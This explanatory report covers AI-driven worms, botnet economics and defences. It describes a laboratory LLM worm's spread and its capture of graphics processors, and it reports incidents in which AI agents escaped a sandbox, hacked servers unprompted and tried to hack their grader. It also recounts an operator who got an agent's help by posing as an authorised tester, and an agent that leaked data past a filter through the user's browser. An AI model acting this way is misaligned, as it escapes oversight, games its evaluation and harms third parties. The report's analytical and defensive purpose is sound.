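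The test network consisted of 33 virtual machines, including Linux and Windows servers and imitations of internet-connected devices. The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, starting with a single copy of the worm. On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, gained administrator-level access to 23.1 machines (70% of the network) and copied itself to 20.4 (62%). The researchers also write that it exploited 73.8% of the network, but that percentage matches 23.1 as a share of the 31.3 weaknesses found.

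The worm sometimes rewrote its own code after a failed attempt, so the researchers could not rely on its logs. They confirmed each infection with separate checks on the machines. For the same reason, they ran the containment controls outside the virtual machines, where the worm could not alter them.

Only 44% of the worm's attempts to exploit a weakness worked, and errors in its code caused two-thirds of the failures. It made up for this by repetition, since after one copy stopped attacking a machine, another could try later with a different approach.

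Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The worm gained full control of them in 41 of 67 attempts (61%), using public information that the researchers had added to its reference material. An old model can therefore exploit new flaws if it has descriptions of them, so owners have less time to install patches than the model's age might suggest.

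The worm took about five days to reach half the network because each target required hundreds of requests to the model. Mirai, by comparison, doubled in size about every 75 minutes in its first hours. Five days would give an alert security team time to react, but faster processors and more efficient models would shorten that time.

The 62% figure is a poor guide to how far such a worm would get in any particular company. The machines in the experiment had no antivirus software or active firewall, and every machine could reach every other. There was no security team, and nobody repaired infected machines. A real company has some well-protected machines, on which the worm would waste time. On the other hand, the researchers deliberately gave the worm no way to hide, and they used a small model that was already behind the best available.

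Another gap in the evidence is that the worm's main runs did not use stolen processors. The researchers had only 30 graphics processors for 15 simultaneous runs, so all the runs shared one pool. Each copy of the worm sent its questions back through the chain of infected machines to the first one, which passed them to the pool. Switching off that first machine would presumably have stopped the worm, so these runs do not test the researchers' claim that it has no single point of control.

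The researchers separately tested whether the worm could capture processors. In 32 attempts, they gave it administrator passwords for machines with real graphics processors, and in 22 of them (69%) it installed a working model and started a new copy. Matsuoka cautions against presenting demonstrations of separate parts of an attack as evidence of a complete campaign. That caution applies here because the worm can spread and can install its model on a captured processor, but nobody has shown it doing both over several generations.

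### Two conditions for lasting spread

A worm keeps spreading only if each copy produces more than one new copy, on average, before someone removes it. If each copy produces an average of 0.9, 1,000 copies lead to 900, those lead to 810, and the outbreak eventually dies out.

In the experiment, 44% of attempts to exploit a weakness worked, and the worm then copied itself to 88% of the machines it had broken into. About 39% of attempts therefore produced a new copy, so a worm needed roughly 2.6 attempts to produce another copy. If only one machine in ten were vulnerable, and the worm spent as long on each of the other nine, it would need about 26 attempts. Whether it could make that many would depend mainly on how quickly owners found and removed it.

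The average number of new infections among one kind of machine can understate how well a worm spreads in a mixed network. Suppose each infected laptop infects 0.5 other laptops and 0.6 servers, while each infected server infects 0.5 other servers and 0.6 laptops. The worm would die out among laptops alone or servers alone, but in a network with both, each copy produces 1.1 new ones. In a similar example by Matsuoka, the combined figure is 1.092, just enough to sustain an outbreak. Isolating the systems and preventing infections from persisting reduces it to 0.381. These values are assumed, but they show how separating networks can stop a worm even while many machines remain vulnerable.

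The second condition is that captured graphics processors must have enough capacity to run the model for all the copies, since most machines cannot run it themselves. If one infected machine in 50 has a suitable processor, and each processor can serve 20 copies, then only 40% of the copies can be served.

Twenty copies per processor is an assumption and may be too high. At the end of the experiment's 15 runs, 30 processors were serving about 300 copies, or ten each. A single processor could handle only about three to six requests at once, but a copy does not need the model while it waits for scans and commands to finish. The table shows how capacity changes with these two numbers.

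| Infected machines with a suitable processor | Capacity at 10 copies per processor | Capacity at 20 copies per processor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 20% |
| 1 in 50 | 20% | 40% |
| 1 in 20 | 50% | 100% |
| 5 in 33, the share of machines designated as having one in the experiment | 152% | 303% |

The test network therefore had an unusually high share of machines meant to have suitable processors. The table's figures also hold only if the worm always installs its model. If it succeeded 69% of the time, as in the separate test, the 40% in the example would fall to about 28%.

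A worm with 40% of the processing capacity it needs might still spread. Its copies would have to wait for the model's output and would work at 40% of full speed, so each would make fewer attempts before it was removed. A shortage of processors therefore makes the first condition harder to meet, but it does not firmly limit the size of a botnet, because an infected machine can flood a website or relay traffic without using a model. The worm needs the model mainly to break into new machines and to reinfect those that owners have cleaned.

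Suitable processors are also very unevenly distributed. Guan and colleagues estimate from Nvidia's revenue and reported prices that the company shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre processors in four years, most of them with enough memory for the model. Few of these are in ordinary offices or homes. A worm could spread through thousands of office computers without finding a suitable processor, then gain more capacity than it needs by entering a single AI cluster.

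The ShadowRay 2.0 attackers hijacked a cluster of more than a thousand machines, and they looked for clusters with the Nvidia A100, one of the two types of processor used in the experiment. If each processor served 20 copies of the worm, 1,000 of them would serve 20,000. But the worm would then depend on one cluster, which its owner could switch off.

### Amodei's warning

The most prominent warning about self-spreading AI comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay calling for slower AI development, Amodei (2026) wrote that within 6 to 12 months (about March to September 2027), a swarm of AI agents could be "capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". The essay puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

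Amodei worries that a swarm could do this but does not predict that it will. The worry rests on an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to and tried to hack the system grading them. The incident did little damage, but Amodei argues that a more capable swarm with equally poor alignment could cause a catastrophe.

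In Amodei's scenario, a company's AI agents would begin attacking without being ordered to, whereas Guan and colleagues built their laboratory worm to spread and launched it themselves. Their experiment is evidence that AI-driven malware can spread by itself once someone releases it, but it did not test whether a company's agents would start an attack on their own.

Some researchers dispute that the agents in the July incident were pursuing their own aims. In *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, Ortutay (2026) quotes the computing professor Vishal Misra, who said the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and blamed lax security in the test environments. Misra may be right about the cause, but a company whose servers the agents entered has the same problem whether or not they had their own aims.

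### The objections

Sabin (2026), in *The agents that could take over the internet*, collected objections from security specialists. Numa Dhamani, of the security company iVerify, said taking over the whole internet would be expensive and nearly impossible because the internet consists of many different networks and technologies. Rob T. Lee, of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, pointed out that an AI swarm needs models and computing power. Providers of commercial models can monitor their use and cut it off, while attackers who run an open model have to pay for the computing. Lee called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". Greg Notch, of the security company Expel, described the idea as "far-fetched" and criticised people who make such forecasts without showing how the concept would become reality.

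Using varied software protects less against a worm that adapts than against one that doesn't. The laboratory worm got into Linux servers, Windows machines and simulated devices within a single run. It exploited 72% of one group of Linux weaknesses, but between 34% and 49% of weaknesses in web applications, Windows permissions and password security. Dhamani's point about separate networks is stronger, because the experiment removed that obstacle by connecting every machine to every other.

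Dhamani also asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Rahul Madduluri, of the security company Doppel, told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global impact. Ortutay recalls that in 2024 a single faulty update from a security company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. That incident is evidence that a few break-ins could do enormous damage, but not that a botnet could keep control of the entire internet, which would require it to reinfect machines faster than their owners clean them.

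When a worm runs on stolen processors, the attacker still has to write it and find the first processor, but then the victims pay for the electricity and hardware. Guan and colleagues conclude that each new infection costs the attacker nothing. Lee's argument about money therefore does not apply to this kind of worm. Computing is still a constraint, though, because the worm has to find the processors. In the example with one suitable processor per 50 machines, it has less than half the capacity it needs.

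Model providers can't directly stop the worm either, because it runs a downloaded copy of an open model and has no account to suspend. Whoever controls the machine can also change the model's instructions and get around many of its refusals. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence told Axios that some attackers had switched to open models after running into Claude's safeguards.

A worm could spread more easily where graphics processors are scarce by also using stolen accounts on commercial models, but each provider could then see its requests and block the accounts. Guan and colleagues deliberately kept their worm from using such accounts.

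The facts do not support a forecast of an internet-wide botnet by September 2027. In the experiment, the worm took five days to reach half of 33 undefended machines, and nobody has shown that captured processors can sustain a worm over many generations. A smaller outbreak is easier to imagine, for instance at a university or company with poorly maintained machines and its own AI cluster. Amodei's case depends on models improving quickly, and the limits seen in the experiment would weaken if small models wrote better code or needed less powerful processors.

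### AI in real attacks

There appears to be no public record of an outbreak of a worm like the one in the experiment. Criminals do use AI to run botnets, and AI agents have broken into systems without being told to.

TrendAI's *Six Minutes to Compromise* describes a small botnet that one person ran through Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. The security company obtained 200 session logs dated 19 March to 21 April 2026. The operator, known as "bandcampro", controlled eight computers in a dental clinic. He asked in Russian which machines were online or what files they held, and the agent wrote and ran the commands to find out. He produced 11% of the text in the logs.

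The six minutes in the title are how long the agent took to set up a new control server after security software began blocking connections to the old one. According to TrendAI's timeline, the bots were not all back online until 2 hours and 40 minutes after the first instruction. The operator took a break during that time, and the old server was still running and receiving some of the traffic. Even so, an operator who can rebuild a control server this easily loses little when someone shuts one down.

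The operator had got the agent to cooperate by claiming to be an authorised security tester. But when he asked whether it could build an "agent-bomb" that would infect as many machines as possible on a network, it refused. TrendAI found that he moved on to other tasks when he could not get around a refusal. The refusal blocked the step that would have turned this botnet into a worm, but it did not prevent the rest of the operation.

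The attack agent that Symantec's decoy recorded in October 2026 had instructions to keep infecting machines without human approval, but the decoy never ran its tools. AI companies' own agents have gone further by accident. *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation* (Sabin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents may have accessed their systems during testing. Jack Cable, who co-wrote a report on a related set of incidents, called the hacks "quite rudimentary". The agents used stolen passwords and exposed keys, much as human attackers do.

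These later cases weaken one objection to Amodei's warning. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were taking part in a hacking test with their safety filters switched off, so their behaviour might have been specific to that test. But another agent, assigned only to find Canadian divorce records from the early 1900s, also started testing for security flaws when it ran into obstacles. It was trying to finish its task, though, not looking for machines where it could install copies of itself.

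On 16 November 2026, Google reported what it called the first fully automated AI cyberattack, run by Russian-speaking hackers with a system named exploit_agent. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a wider move from simple prompting to groups of autonomous agents. An automated attack is not necessarily a worm. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the tools give up stealth for speed and leave noisy traces. A worm that behaved this way would spread faster, but defenders would have a better chance of removing each copy before it produced another.

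## Why does the harm reach people other than the system's owner?

Attackers usually hijack a machine to use it against somebody else. The victims of the resulting traffic flood or fraud bear most of the loss, while the machine's owner may notice nothing. This loss is an external cost, meaning one that a person's decision imposes on others. Owners who consider only their own losses will spend too little on security. AI servers are a partial exception, because a stranger who mines cryptocurrency on one can cost its owner thousands of dollars a month.

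### How the harm spreads

Each machine contributes very little of the traffic in a denial-of-service attack. If 10,000 machines each send 100 megabits per second, the target receives 1 terabit per second. These numbers are realistic. On 6 October 2025, the Aisuru botnet sent 29.6 terabits per second at a test server. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) put the botnet at about 300,000 machines, or 99 megabits per second each if all took part. Cloudflare's estimates of Aisuru's size are higher, which would make each machine's share smaller.

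The traffic can also slow the internet for people near the infected machines. Steven Ferguson, an engineer at the Australian provider Global Secure Layer, told KrebsOnSecurity that attackers had sent 500 gigabits per second out through Comcast's network alone. He expected this to cause congestion for customers with no infected device. Comcast replied that its network was handling the traffic. Dobbins (2025) reports in *ASERT Threat Summary* that outgoing floods of more than a terabit per second disrupted several broadband networks. He adds that some floods of small packets overloaded parts of large routers, which then dropped bystanders' traffic too. Dobbins does not name the networks, and he works for Netscout, which sells equipment for suppressing such floods.

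Companies sometimes protect themselves by cutting off the victim of an attack. OVH dropped TCPShield, which defends more than 50,000 Minecraft servers, after an attack by the Aisuru botnet in October 2025. Ferguson said that the attacks had congested OVH's connections in Miami for weeks. OVH had to consider its other customers, even though TCPShield had done nothing wrong.

Criminals who relay traffic through a hijacked home connection make the consumer "appear responsible", as the FBI warned in *Evading Residential Proxy Networks*. For example, a thief with a stolen bank password can rent an IP address in the account holder's city, so the bank is less likely to flag the login. The account holder loses money, and police may visit the household whose IP address the thief used, a risk that The Week mentions in *How ‘residential proxy networks’ invite hackers into your home*.

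The FBI advises businesses to block IP addresses known to belong to relay networks. This is sensible for the business, but it also shuts out everyone else in the device owner's household. Internet providers reassign home IP addresses, so a block may outlast the infection and affect the next customer who receives the address.

Stolen credentials extend the harm to an organisation's customers. Lumelsky and Elbaz found that the ShadowRay 2.0 attackers had taken a password that gave full control of a database behind a working application. On compromised clusters, the attackers could also read users' requests to AI applications. These users had no way of knowing that the company ran Ray or had left it open to the internet.

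Hijacked machines also help attackers reach new victims, as happened with Mirai's cameras, the Ray clusters and Guan and colleagues' laboratory worm. An insecure device remains useful to criminals even after police shut down its botnet. When US authorities seized the control servers of the Rapper Bot botnet in August 2025, rivals including Aisuru took over its devices. Dobbins told KrebsOnSecurity that new attackers generally compromise such devices within minutes, even if owners restart and clean them.

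### Why owners spend too little

Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. His first example is fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries became careless and fraud spread. American banks suffered less fraud even though they spent less on security.

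Like the careless banks, owners of hijacked computers have little incentive to prevent harm that falls on others. Anderson credits the economist Hal Varian with observing that people might happily spend $100 on antivirus software to protect themselves, but would hardly spend $1 to stop their computers attacking Amazon or Microsoft.

A simple model shows how large the gap can be. Suppose that protection costs *c* and prevents a compromise that would otherwise happen with probability *p*. The compromise would cost the owner *L* and everyone else *E*. An owner who considers only personal losses buys protection when

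*c* < *pL*

but society as a whole gains whenever

*c* < *p*(*L* + *E*).

Suppose protection costs $100 and an unprotected system has a 10% chance of being compromised, which would cost the owner $200 and other people $2,000. The owner would spend $100 to avoid an expected loss of $20, but society would avoid an expected loss of $220 and come out $120 ahead. With these numbers, any protection that costs between $20 and $220 is worthwhile for society, but the owner has no financial reason to buy it.

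The hardest number to estimate is *E*. If a flood from 10,000 machines costs its victim $1 million, an equal share is $100 per machine, so a machine would have to take part in 20 such floods to do $2,000 of harm. But removing one machine from a flood might prevent no harm. A 1-terabit flood could lose 9,000 of its 10,000 machines and still be large enough, by Cloudflare's estimate, to knock most unprotected data centres offline. Each owner can truthfully argue that fixing one machine would have made no difference, but if they all leave their machines unfixed for that reason, the flood goes ahead.

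Anderson compares this to villagers who graze sheep on shared land. A villager who adds a sheep gets almost all the benefit, while the damage to the grass is spread thinly over everyone. In 2000, Camp and Wolfram compared the owner of an insecure computer to someone burning a coal fire, who bears only part of the harm from the smoke. They proposed a market in vulnerability credits, like the one in carbon credits, according to *Information Security Economics*.

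### When other people's neglect makes protection pointless

An owner's neglect can also give other owners less reason to protect themselves, as Kunreuther and Heal (2002) show in *Interdependent Security*. Their main example is an airline deciding whether to screen bags for bombs. It can screen its own passengers' bags, but not those that arrive on connecting flights from another airline.

Suppose two airlines each face a 20% chance of a $1,000 loss from their own unscreened bags and a 10% chance of the same loss from unscreened bags transferred from the other. Screening costs each airline $185. If the second airline screens, the first gains by screening too, because it avoids an expected loss of $200. If the second doesn't, screening saves the first only $180, because one time in ten a transferred bag would have caused the loss anyway. So if neither airline screens, neither gains by starting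 alone, and both can remain at an expected loss of $280 when they could have been safe for $185 each.

The effect can be much stronger in a computer network, because a virus can damage many machines while a bomb explodes only once. Kunreuther and Heal assume that an owner can protect a computer against attacks from outside, but not against other machines on the same internal network. With the percentages and loss from the airline example, protecting a computer is worth $180 if the network has one unprotected machine, about $70 if it has ten, and $1 if it has fifty.

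This model fits a company's internal network, or a home where an infected television box can reach other devices. It fits the open internet less well, because a strong password protects a camera from guessing attacks no matter how many cameras elsewhere are infected. The model also assumes that owners know the risks and costs, but few do.

### Who has paid for botnet attacks

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to measure what an attack costs device owners by infecting several devices with a confined copy of Mirai and recording how much electricity and data it used. From these measurements, they estimated that the 2016 attack on Brian Krebs's website, which involved 24,000 devices, cost the devices' owners $323,973.75, or about $13.50 per device, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2018).

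Krebs considered even $13.50 too high, with good reason. The malware barely increased electricity use, so most of the total is an assumed charge for extra data, but many households pay a flat rate. The researchers replied that internet providers still have to carry the traffic and may eventually raise their prices. If so, part of this "owner's cost" is an external cost that all the provider's customers share.

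The attacker had rented the devices for a few hundred dollars. Akamai, which was protecting the website for free, estimated that continued protection could cost millions. It withdrew because the flood was affecting paying customers, and the site was offline for nearly four days. If "millions" meant $2 million, the defence would have cost $83 per attacking device, about six times the study's estimate of the cost to the device's owner.

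Defence has since become more expensive. Robert Coelho, who has spent years protecting game servers, told KrebsOnSecurity in October 2025 that, by his estimate, a company needed at least $1 million a month just for enough network capacity to cope with Aisuru's attacks. Most attacks cost far less. In a Netscout report that KrebsOnSecurity cites, 56% of organisations put their losses from denial-of-service attacks in 2017 at between $10,000 and $100,000.

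The largest documented losses come from fraud relayed through infected devices. The Justice Department's *911 S5 Botnet Dismantled and Its Administrator Arrested* describes a network of infected home computers with more than 19 million internet addresses. Criminals who rented these addresses filed about 560,000 fraudulent unemployment claims, which cost the US government over $5.9 billion, according to Nextgov's *US disables global cybercrime network that enabled theft of billions* (2024). The alleged operator earned $99 million, so the public lost about $60 for every dollar he made. Better security on those computers might not have saved all of that money, because the criminals could have rented addresses elsewhere.

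A smaller relay network can also do serious damage. SocksEscort had only about 8,000 infected routers for sale in February 2026, the month before police shut it down, though it had offered some 369,000 addresses since 2020. The IRS's *Authorities dismantle global malicious proxy service that deployed malware* (2026) lists a cryptocurrency customer who lost $1 million, a manufacturer that lost $700,000, and military card holders who lost $100,000. None of these victims had any connection to the routers' owners.

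### Do owners of AI servers have more reason to act?

The owner of an AI server can lose far more than the owner of a camera. Lumelsky and Elbaz put the rental price of an Nvidia A100 graphics processor at $3 to $4 an hour in November 2025. At $3.50, an intruder who mines cryptocurrency on eight of them around the clock for 30 days uses $20,160 worth of computing. If the owner faces a 10% chance of this, protection that prevents it is worth up to about $2,000 to the owner, even without counting anyone else's losses.

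The $20,160 is the value of the computing and may not appear as an extra charge. An owner who rents the processors by the month pays the same whether or not an intruder mines on them, and loses little if the processors would otherwise have been idle. An intruder who takes only 60% of the capacity, as the ShadowRay 2.0 attackers often did, uses about $12,000 worth and is harder to notice.

A flood costs the same owner much less because it uses the network connection rather than the graphics processors. An hour of flooding at 100 megabits per second sends 45 gigabytes, which costs $4.50 if the hosting company charges 10 cents per gigabyte. The table shows how the owner's loss depends on what the intruder does.

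| What the intruder does | What the owner loses | Who else is harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Mines on eight graphics processors for 30 days | About $20,000 of computing | Few people directly |
| Sends a flood for one hour at 100 megabits per second | About $4.50 in data charges, or nothing at a flat rate | The target and others on the same network |
| Relays criminals' traffic | Some data charges, perhaps a visit from the police | Victims of fraud and break-ins |
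| Copies stored credentials | Anything from nothing to the company's own data | Customers and other organisations whose systems the credentials open |

Servers in data centres also tend to have faster connections than homes. A server with a 10-gigabit connection could send as much attack traffic as 100 home devices with 100-megabit connections. At the same assumed price, an hour of this traffic would cost the server's owner $450, which the owner might notice, but an owner on a flat rate would see no extra charge.

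An owner who puts a Ray cluster behind a firewall to keep out cryptocurrency miners also stops intruders from using the same opening to flood other systems with traffic or steal passwords. Owners who protect themselves from mining therefore protect other people too, but only if they prevent the break-in. An owner who only watches for high bills may never notice an intruder who relays traffic without using the graphics processors.

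Owners may not act even when they could lose a lot of money. The ShadowRay 2.0 attackers hijacked a $3-million-a-year cluster whose owner had a strong financial reason to close it to outsiders, but may not have known it was exposed. In a large organisation, the engineer who opens a cluster to save time may also work in a different department from the person who pays for it.

### Who should be liable?

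A common principle in legal theory is that liability should fall on whoever can best manage the risk. This principle is hard to apply to botnets because a device's owner, its maker and the developers of its software each control part of the risk.

In the model, making owners liable for harm to other people would raise an owner's expected cost from $20 to $220, so the owner would buy the $100 protection. A smaller penalty for leaving the machine unprotected could also work, as long as it cost the owner more than $80 on average. In the airline example, a fine of just over $5 would make each airline screen its bags, whatever the other did.

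Kunreuther and Heal like liability in theory but doubt that courts could apply it cheaply, because proving who caused a loss is slow and expensive. Investigators needed months to establish which bag had carried the bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988. Traffic floods are easier to trace. Dobbins points out that devices in the Aisuru botnet cannot forge their addresses, so an internet provider can match the traffic to a subscriber. However, a victim who sued 10,000 households for $100 each would probably spend more on lawyers than the claims were worth. When a thief relays fraud through a household's device, the address leads to that household, which the thief was also exploiting.

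Many households cannot fix their devices. Censys explains that makers usually supply firmware as a single sealed file, so an owner cannot replace one faulty part. Once the maker stops issuing updates, the only remedy is to buy a new device. A company that runs a Ray cluster, however, can put it behind a firewall, so the case for owner liability is much stronger for businesses than for households.

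Makers can often reduce the risk more cheaply than owners can. A maker can give every device its own password at the factory, while millions of owners would each have to learn how to change one. If this reduced the cost of protection in the model from $100 to $2 per device, the owner's $20 expected loss would be enough to justify it.

Without liability, makers have little reason to secure their products because buyers cannot see how secure a product is. Anderson explains the problem with a market in used cars, half of them worth $3,000 and half worth $1,000. Buyers who cannot tell them apart offer $2,000. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so only bad cars remain and the price falls to $1,000. The Berkeley researchers similarly argued that people buy connected devices based on price because they cannot judge the software.

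Holding makers liable is difficult mainly because several companies may have contributed to one product. In July 2026, Censys found more than 500,000 machines running Boa, a web server program discontinued in 2005. Boa often reaches products through chip suppliers' software kits, so the company selling the finished device may not know it is there. A court would have to decide how much each company should have checked. A judgment is also hard to collect from a maker that has closed or has no assets in the victim's country.

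Software maintainers can sometimes protect even more people with a single change. If Ray had required a password from the start, strangers could not have submitted jobs to exposed clusters. According to Anderson, companies leave out such protections because they make a platform harder for developers to use, and a company that wants to attract developers would rather leave security to its users.

However, the maintainers of Ray told users to keep Ray on a controlled network, and many of the victims did not. Open-source developers also earn nothing from most users, and volunteers might stop publishing if they risked lawsuits. Even Lumelsky and Elbaz, who criticise the maintainers, tell Ray's users that "the technical burden of securing open source is yours."

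These objections are weaker for Ray than for a volunteer project, because Anyscale sells products based on it. The warning about controlled networks also doesn't excuse the flaw behind the later browser attack on Ray. A narrow duty to provide safe default settings would address much of the criticism without making maintainers liable for every misuse. Users who deliberately turned off the password would still be responsible for that choice.

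Varian proposed making internet providers pay for the damage from traffic floods that start on their networks. Providers could then press their customers to install protection or include it in the subscription. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) reports that over 87% of infected devices are on broadband networks, so providers are well placed to reach most of the owners. But providers did not make or choose the devices, and the threat of damages might lead them to disconnect customers on weak evidence.

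Insurance would not solve the problem by itself. An insurer normally pays for its own customers' losses, whoever caused them, so it has no reason to offer those customers a discount for protecting strangers. Kunreuther and Heal note that a single insurer covering everyone would have a reason to offer one, because it would also pay for the strangers' losses.

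## What can the operator of an AI system do?

An operator can prevent many takeovers by keeping AI services off the public internet and requiring a login. Neither measure protects an agent that fetches malicious instructions itself, so agents also need limits on what they can reach and do. The case for the first two measures is strong because attackers cannot exploit a service that refuses their connection. The advice to limit agents relies more on expert judgement, although researchers have tested parts of it.

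### Keeping attackers out

An inventory is a list of every AI service an organisation runs, with its address, its version, the person responsible and the passwords and keys it holds. It doesn't block attacks by itself, but the operator needs it to know which open ports to close. Lumelsky and Elbaz point out that many AI products contain or depend on Ray, so a company can run Ray without having chosen it. Asking each department what it runs would miss those copies, so the operator should also scan the organisation's internet addresses from outside and compare the results with the list.

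The list should also include agents. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends a register of approved agents. Operators should regularly compare it with the agents actually running and deny access to any that are not on it.

Each service should then have a private address, which only machines on the internal network can reach. Staff elsewhere can connect through a VPN, an encrypted link into that network. Lumelsky and Elbaz advise against letting Ray listen on 0.0.0.0 for convenience, and they also recommend a firewall. A private address would have stopped the ShadowRay attackers from submitting jobs, but it doesn't stop the later browser attack on Ray or an intruder who already controls another machine on the network.

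Authentication helps in both of those cases, because the attacker also needs a valid password or key. Open-source Ray did not enforce authentication until November 2025, according to *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025). Ray 2.52.0 added tokens, which are secret strings that a program must send with its requests, but GitLab's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) warns that they are off unless the operator turns them on. A fully updated cluster can therefore still accept jobs from strangers. After CISA listed the browser flaw in August 2026, Anyscale said it was working to make tokens the default but gave no date.

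Ollama has no built-in login, so the operator has to put a proxy in front of it that checks who is sending each request before passing it on. Lumelsky and Elbaz recommend the same for Ray's dashboard. The proxy gives no protection if the server's own port stays open, because strangers can bypass it.

A login on the AI service doesn't protect the rest of the machine. On 12 June 2026, the security company Darktrace detected an AI gateway mining cryptocurrency. *When AI Infrastructure Becomes Part of the Attack Surface* (Arribas Lopez, 2026) reports that the machine's remote login port was open to the internet and had received many short connections, which suggests that someone was guessing passwords. The records don't show whether a guess succeeded, but if one did, the attacker got in without going through the AI software.

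Updates fix known flaws, but only in the copies that the operator updates. Anyscale warns that old versions of Ray remain in lists that specify exact software versions, in templates for new machines and in long-running notebooks. An operator can update one cluster and later start another from a vulnerable template. Updates also cannot fix a flaw that has no patch yet, such as the one in MONAI Label. In advice on AI models that discover software flaws, NCSC New Zealand (2026) tells organisations to check that they can detect and contain intruders as well as keep them out.

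### Limiting what an intruder can reach

A short-lived credential expires automatically, so a thief has little time to use it. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends credentials that expire when the job is complete. The key used to publish the altered Cline release still worked eight days after the flaw became public, because Cline had deleted the wrong key. A key that lasted one day would have expired by then.

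Expiring credentials are less useful while the intruder still controls the machine. Lumelsky and Elbaz found hijacked machines with access to Amazon cloud roles, which give programs on the machine temporary credentials and replace them when they expire. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the UK's NCSC suggests having a proxy add the credential to each request after the request leaves the agent, so the agent never holds it. An intruder could still misuse the agent's access but could not copy the credential and use it elsewhere.

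Network separation divides a network into parts and restricts the connections between them. It can block connections from a Ray cluster to the company's databases, but it cannot stop malware from spreading inside the cluster, because the machines there have to communicate. Shared storage can still expose company data. The ShadowRay 2.0 attackers could access a company archive on a network drive attached to the hijacked server.

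### Outbound filtering

Outbound filtering limits which destinations a machine may contact. After a break-in, attackers usually need the machine to make outgoing connections to download malware, receive orders, send off stolen passwords, report to a mining pool or flood a victim with traffic. A filter that allows only a short list of destinations can interrupt any of these steps. It also helps protect outsiders whom the hijacked machine might be used to attack. NVIDIA's red team, which looks for weaknesses by attacking systems, treats such a filter as mandatory for agents.

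Allowing connections only to approved destinations is much stronger than blocking known bad ones. The ShadowRay 2.0 attackers fetched some files through a site that relays content from GitHub, possibly to evade rules against contacting GitHub directly. An allow list would have blocked the relay site too. Blocking unusual ports would not have stopped the mining, because the miner used an encrypted connection on port 443, as ordinary secure websites do.

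An allow list doesn't protect against malicious content on approved sites where anyone can publish. If the list includes GitHub, a machine can still read PoeLLM's poem or download a planted project. An organisation can avoid this by copying the software it needs to an internal server and letting its AI machines download only from there. But somebody has to maintain the copies, and developers have to wait for new packages.

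The NCSC describes four levels of network restriction, from unlimited access to a locally hosted model with no external access. For especially risky work, it recommends a disconnected environment with tools and information downloaded in advance. An agent that has to research current prices or news cannot work offline. For such cases, the NCSC suggests a proxy that requires a person's approval for any connection outside the agreed limits.

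The filter also has to cover every program on the machine. The assistant ZeroClaw blocked outgoing connections by one common download program. In tests by Spira and colleagues, the agent got around this by opening the user's browser at a web address belonging to the researchers, with the private conversation included in the link. This worked in all ten trials. A filter on the network would have applied to the browser too.

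Filtering outbound connections does not help the owner of a model server that is open to the internet, because strangers start the connections from outside and the server's answers go back as ordinary replies.

### Watching processors and traffic

Monitoring detects a break-in only after it has happened, so it shortens an attack but does not prevent one. Comparing processor use with the jobs that staff have scheduled is a better test than a fixed threshold, because an alarm set at 90 per cent would have missed the ShadowRay clusters where the miner stayed near 60 per cent. The readings should come from the processors themselves, since Ray's dashboard showed hijacked processors as idle.

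Antivirus software is an unreliable substitute for other defenses. Lumelsky and Elbaz checked a cryptocurrency miner from an attack campaign with VirusTotal, a service that runs many scanners on one file, and 28 of 65 scanners flagged it. In another case, they found that an attacker's remote command line had been open for 22 hours.

Darktrace detected the miner on the AI gateway from its network traffic. The machine downloaded a 3.42-megabyte file and, a few minutes later, began to contact a mining pool repeatedly. Each connection looked like normal web traffic, but Darktrace noticed the destination, the number of connections and that the machine had never behaved this way before. Arribas Lopez works for Darktrace, which sells this kind of monitoring. One success also doesn't show how many miners the monitoring misses.

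On a model server, the most useful record is the number of requests from each user. This is another reason to require a login, since without one the owner cannot tell a colleague's requests from a stranger's.

### Isolating agents and limiting their permissions

An agent is safest on a separate machine, physical or virtual, that holds only what the task requires. A developer can copy one project onto it and leave out email, saved passwords and personal files. The NCSC says agents should always run in a sandbox. It published this advice on 20 August 2026 and expects to replace it with formal guidance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

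The best test result for this measure comes from the AgentWorm experiments, in which OpenClaw's sandbox stopped the worm. But a sandbox that discards every change after a session would also delete the owner's legitimate notes and settings, which would be a nuisance in a personal assistant.

Isolation protects the owner better than it protects other people. NanoClaw runs its agents in containers, which separate them from the rest of the computer. When Spira and colleagues reported that a planted skill could give an outsider command-line access, the project replied that this was within its design because the intruder could not leave the container. The owner's files may well be safe, but if the container has internet access, the intruder can still use it to relay traffic or attack websites, which makes the machine a bot. An isolated agent therefore also needs outbound filtering.

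A sandbox can also fail. According to the accountancy body ICAEW, the agents in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI escaped their sandbox by exploiting a vulnerability they had found in it. In another incident, an agent in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute accessed GitHub without specific prompting. It did not need to escape a sandbox because the testers had deliberately allowed the internet connection it used.

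Permissions limit what an agent can do inside its environment. The Australian guidance gives the example of an agent that installs security patches and can change any file on a company's devices. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs, destroying evidence. If the agent had permission to change only the software it patches, it could not delete the logs even if the model tried to. The guidance also recommends checking permissions at every action, since an approval from the start of a session may be out of date.

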